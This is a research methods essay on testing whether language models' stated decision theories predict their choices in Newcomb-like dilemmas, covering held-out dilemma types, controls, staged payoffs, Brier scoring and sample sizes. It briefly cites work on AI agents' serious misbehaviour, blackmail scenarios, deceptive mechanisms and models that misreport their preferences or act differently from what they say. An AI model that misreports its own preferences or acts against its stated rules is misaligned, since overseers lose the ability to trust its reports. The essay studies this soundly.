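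In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better than anything the model said about itself. If most models refuse to pay in the termite dilemma, a forecaster can predict that a new model will also refuse, without asking which decision theory it endorses.

A forecaster who invents dilemmas similar to the new one and runs the model on them may get poor evidence of what it will choose. Blandfort and Pawar had an AI generate scenarios from descriptions of their tests, then used each model's behaviour in those scenarios as a forecast. The average correlation with real behaviour was only 0.14, compared with 0.24 for showing a model the exact questions and asking it to predict its own behaviour. The invented scenarios did much better (0.56) on one set about serious misbehaviour by AI agents, but it is hard to know beforehand when they will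 be good evidence.

### Choosing the dilemmas

A test of stated rules should hold out whole types of dilemma. If researchers divided their questions at random, almost every test question would closely resemble one in the battery, and past choices forecast best on such questions. Researchers could instead record a model's choices in every type but one, forecast its choices in the remaining type, and repeat this for each type. Smolin and Wilder did something similar with areas and with ways of wording a decision.

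The dilemma types in the test set have to differ in structure from those in the battery. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, so if one is in the test set, the other should not be in the battery. Researchers also need to mark the held-out dilemmas where rules that fit the model's record predict different choices, since the two methods should differ most on those.

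DTBench would be a reasonable first set of questions. Epoch AI's data already include the share of each model's attitude answers that agree with EDT, though a forecaster would want the individual answers. DTBench would be a poor test set, because models may have seen its questions or the papers behind them, as Mythos 5 had with XOR blackmail. Researchers should write new dilemmas for the held-out test, keep them private until it is over, and check them with specialists who don't know the model's answers. They could also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a published problem.

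A model's choice in an unfamiliar dilemma can be hard to forecast for reasons unrelated to its rule. Mayne and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which a model's explanation states that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know its estimate of the bill's weight. Similarly, a model's choice in a dilemma may depend on its estimate of a predictor's accuracy. The new dilemmas should therefore state the payoffs and probabilities, at least in a first test.

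Each dilemma also needs a control version without the feature that is supposed to matter. When Kundu and colleagues told models that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, Gemini, Grok and Qwen still cooperated to some extent. A forecaster who saw only the versions with high scores might attribute cooperation to a decision rule when the mere mention of similarity had produced it.

### Recording the statements

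Researchers should record the model's statements before showing it any of the new dilemmas, and in separate conversations, so that a statement can't influence the choice it is meant to predict. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test, asked about the smoking lesion in the same conversations, after models had answered Newcomb's problem. Its author also asked some of the questions from a personal account that might have had saved preferences, then repeated them anonymously and got much the same results.

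Asking can also produce an answer that did not exist before. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have picked a secret number. Suppose the model runs without randomness until the user asks for the number, and only its final reply is sampled randomly. Every run is identical up to that question, so if the runs then give different numbers, the model can't have picked those numbers earlier. Similarly, a model that names FDT may have settled on it only while answering.

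Researchers should question the model in several wordings, sample each wording repeatedly, and allow neutral answers, as Mahajan and colleagues did. They should also ask what would change the model's choice.

At least two people or AI systems should then independently use the stated rule to forecast the model's choices, without seeing those choices. How often their forecasts disagree gives a rough idea of how precise the rule is.

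### The forecasts to compare

The main test compares forecasts made with and without the model's stated rule. Researchers can keep the forecaster's skill constant by using the same AI forecaster for both, in separate conversations.

| Information given to the forecaster | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Recorded choices | how far the record goes by itself |
| Statement | predictive validity of the stated rule |
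| Recorded choices and statement | incremental validity of the stated rule |
| Recorded choices and another model's statement | whether it matters which model made the statement |
| Recorded choices and calibrated evaluations of the new dilemma | whether asking about the particular case works better |
| Other models' choices in the new dilemma | how far models simply behave alike |

The fourth forecast uses another model's statement as a control for the third, because reading any sensible statement about decision theory might remind the forecaster of considerations that matter to many models. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with another model's, most of the benefit remained. The other model should have made the same or nearly the same recorded choices but state a different theory, because the control is useless if both models state the same one, such as FDT.

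Such pairs may be rare, because two models seldom agree on a hundred dilemmas. Researchers could try to create them by training copies of one model. Atkinson and colleagues built pairs that made almost equally good choices but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences, which is close to what this test requires.

To make the calibrated forecast, researchers would ask the model to evaluate the options in every dilemma, old and new, in separate conversations. They could ask how likely it is to choose each option, whether paying would mean giving in to a threat, and what a typical AI would do. They would then estimate how these evaluations relate to the model's choices in the battery, and use that relationship to predict its choices in the new dilemmas. Following Bernheim and colleagues, they should first check whether a relationship estimated on Newcomb problems and twin dilemmas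 also holds for the other recorded types of dilemma.

This forecast has an advantage over the stated rule because the model is given the new dilemma before it makes its evaluations. If it predicts choices better, forecasters would do better to ask the model about the specific dilemma when they can. This method can't be used for a dilemma that nobody has thought of yet.

Blandfort and Pawar come closest to running this test, though they studied behaviours such as lying and bias rather than decision theory. They compared separate forecasts and also trained a method to combine other models' behaviour with a model's own predictions. In each set of tests, the combined forecast did about as well as the better of the two separate ones, but did not beat it. Combining forecasts may therefore improve on using past choices alone mainly by showing when to switch to the model's statement, as in the illustration.

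### Staging dilemmas with real payoffs

Researchers can stage the twin dilemma and most of the others with a language model. For Newcomb's problem, they can run the model on the same prompt many times beforehand and fill the opaque box if the model takes only that box in most runs. If it does so in 90% of runs, this predictor will be right about 90% of the time. The prompt has to state that accuracy truthfully, which may take a few attempts because changing the stated figure can change the model's choices.

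For the termite letter, researchers also decide at random whether the house has termites. They run the model on the letter in advance, then deliver the letter in the real run only if the house has no termites and the model paid, or the house has termites and the model refused.

The payoffs could come out of a budget that the agent needs for the rest of its task, so that its choices have consequences. Researchers could also give the model a written version of each staged dilemma in another conversation, to see whether it chooses differently when its choice takes effect. Forecasts should cover both versions, since a stated rule might predict what a model writes about blackmail but not what it does with its budget.

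### Scoring the forecasts

Counting correct forecasts treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast alike. The Brier score takes confidence into account. If p is the forecast probability that the model will pay, and y is 1 if it pays and 0 if it refuses, the score for that choice is

(p − y)².

Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast that the model will pay scores 0.04 if it pays and 0.64 if it refuses, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time averages about 0.20 by always saying 99%, but 0.16 by always saying 80%. The statement's incremental validity is how much the average score improves when the forecaster has the statement as well as the record.

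Models can answer the same dilemma differently each time, so researchers need repeated samples. With 20 samples, the estimated rate for a model that pays half the time has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If a model pays in 60% of runs, even a forecaster who correctly says 60% would score 0.24 on average. To handle this kind of limit, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how well a perfect predictor could do given the noise in their measurements, and excluded tests in which a model's behaviour was too noisy or hardly varied.

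Each sampled answer must come from its own fresh reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about a case five times, then sampled five answers from each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning they continued from. With that much correlation, the 25 answers contain about as much information as 8 independent ones (25/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 8).

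The test also needs a rule for refusals. When Fable 5 refused to answer some questions, Cooper and colleagues used Claude Opus 5's answers to calculate Fable 5's overall score for conceptual reasoning. That may be reasonable for a leaderboard, but in this test it would mean scoring a forecast about one model against another model's choice. It would be better to treat refusal as a third possible outcome and ask forecasters for its probability too.

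Researchers should also commit to their forecasts and methods before seeing the test results. In Blandfort and Pawar's development data, models predicted themselves better than they predicted others mainly in two sets of tests. In the final test data, that advantage nearly disappeared in one set and became a disadvantage in the other.

### How many dilemmas a test needs

Suppose one method is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and that each forecasts its own set of independent dilemmas. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need

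(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

dilemmas for each method. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. If both methods forecast the same dilemmas and disagree about 26% of them, as in the earlier hypothetical test, about 200 dilemmas would be enough.

However, a forecaster who gets one version of Parfit's hitchhiker right will probably get the others right too, so ten versions provide less evidence than ten independent dilemmas. If each type has m dilemmas and forecasting success has a correlation of ρ between dilemmas of the same type, the required number of dilemmas is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten dilemmas of each type and a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 290 to about 1,070, covering 107 types.

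Writing more dilemmas of the same types doesn't solve the problem, because k types can't provide more information than k/ρ independent dilemmas, where ρ is the correlation between dilemmas of the same type. If ρ is 0.3, 20 types provide at most as much information as 67 independent dilemmas. The literature relies mainly on about six problems, so researchers would have to invent many new types or settle for detecting only large differences.

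Researchers could test fewer dilemmas by concentrating on those where rules that the battery does not distinguish lead to different choices. In the illustration, predictions from the stated rule are right 81.5% of the time in these dilemmas, and predictions from past choices are right 60% of the time. Detecting a difference that large takes only about 66 independent dilemmas for each method, or about 150 if they come from 30 types with five dilemmas each. Sampling each answer more times would not reduce the number of types needed.

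### What would count for and against stated rules

The clearest evidence for stated rules would be that adding a model's own statement to its record of past choices improves forecasts in held-out types of dilemma, and does so more than adding another model's statement. The improvement should be largest where the rules that fit the record predict different choices. If the improvement also appeared in staged dilemmas, that would be good evidence that the stated rule helps predict what the model does as an agent.

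Other results would have different implications.

| Result in held-out dilemmas | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The statement predicts well but adds nothing to the record. | It summarises choices the forecaster already knows. |
| Another model's statement helps just as much. | The forecaster is learning about models or decision theory in general. |
| The statement helps only in the conversation where the model made it. | The statement influences the choice. |
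| The statement helps with written dilemmas but not staged ones. | The model discusses decision theory consistently but acts differently. |
| Calibrated evaluations help and the stated rule does not. | The model's reactions to a case are more informative than its general theory. |

The strongest evidence against stated rules would be if they didn't improve forecasts in a test that was large enough to detect an improvement, used dilemmas where the rules recommend different choices, and included models that choose differently. If every model chooses alike, a statement can't add much. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models in a test of which subjects they find difficult, compared with up to about 97% in tests of whether AI agents follow policies. Finding no benefit would therefore be much stronger evidence against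 stated rules in the second kind of test than in the first. Nobody has yet made that estimate for Newcomb-like problems, but researchers could do so from models' recorded choices before collecting any statements.
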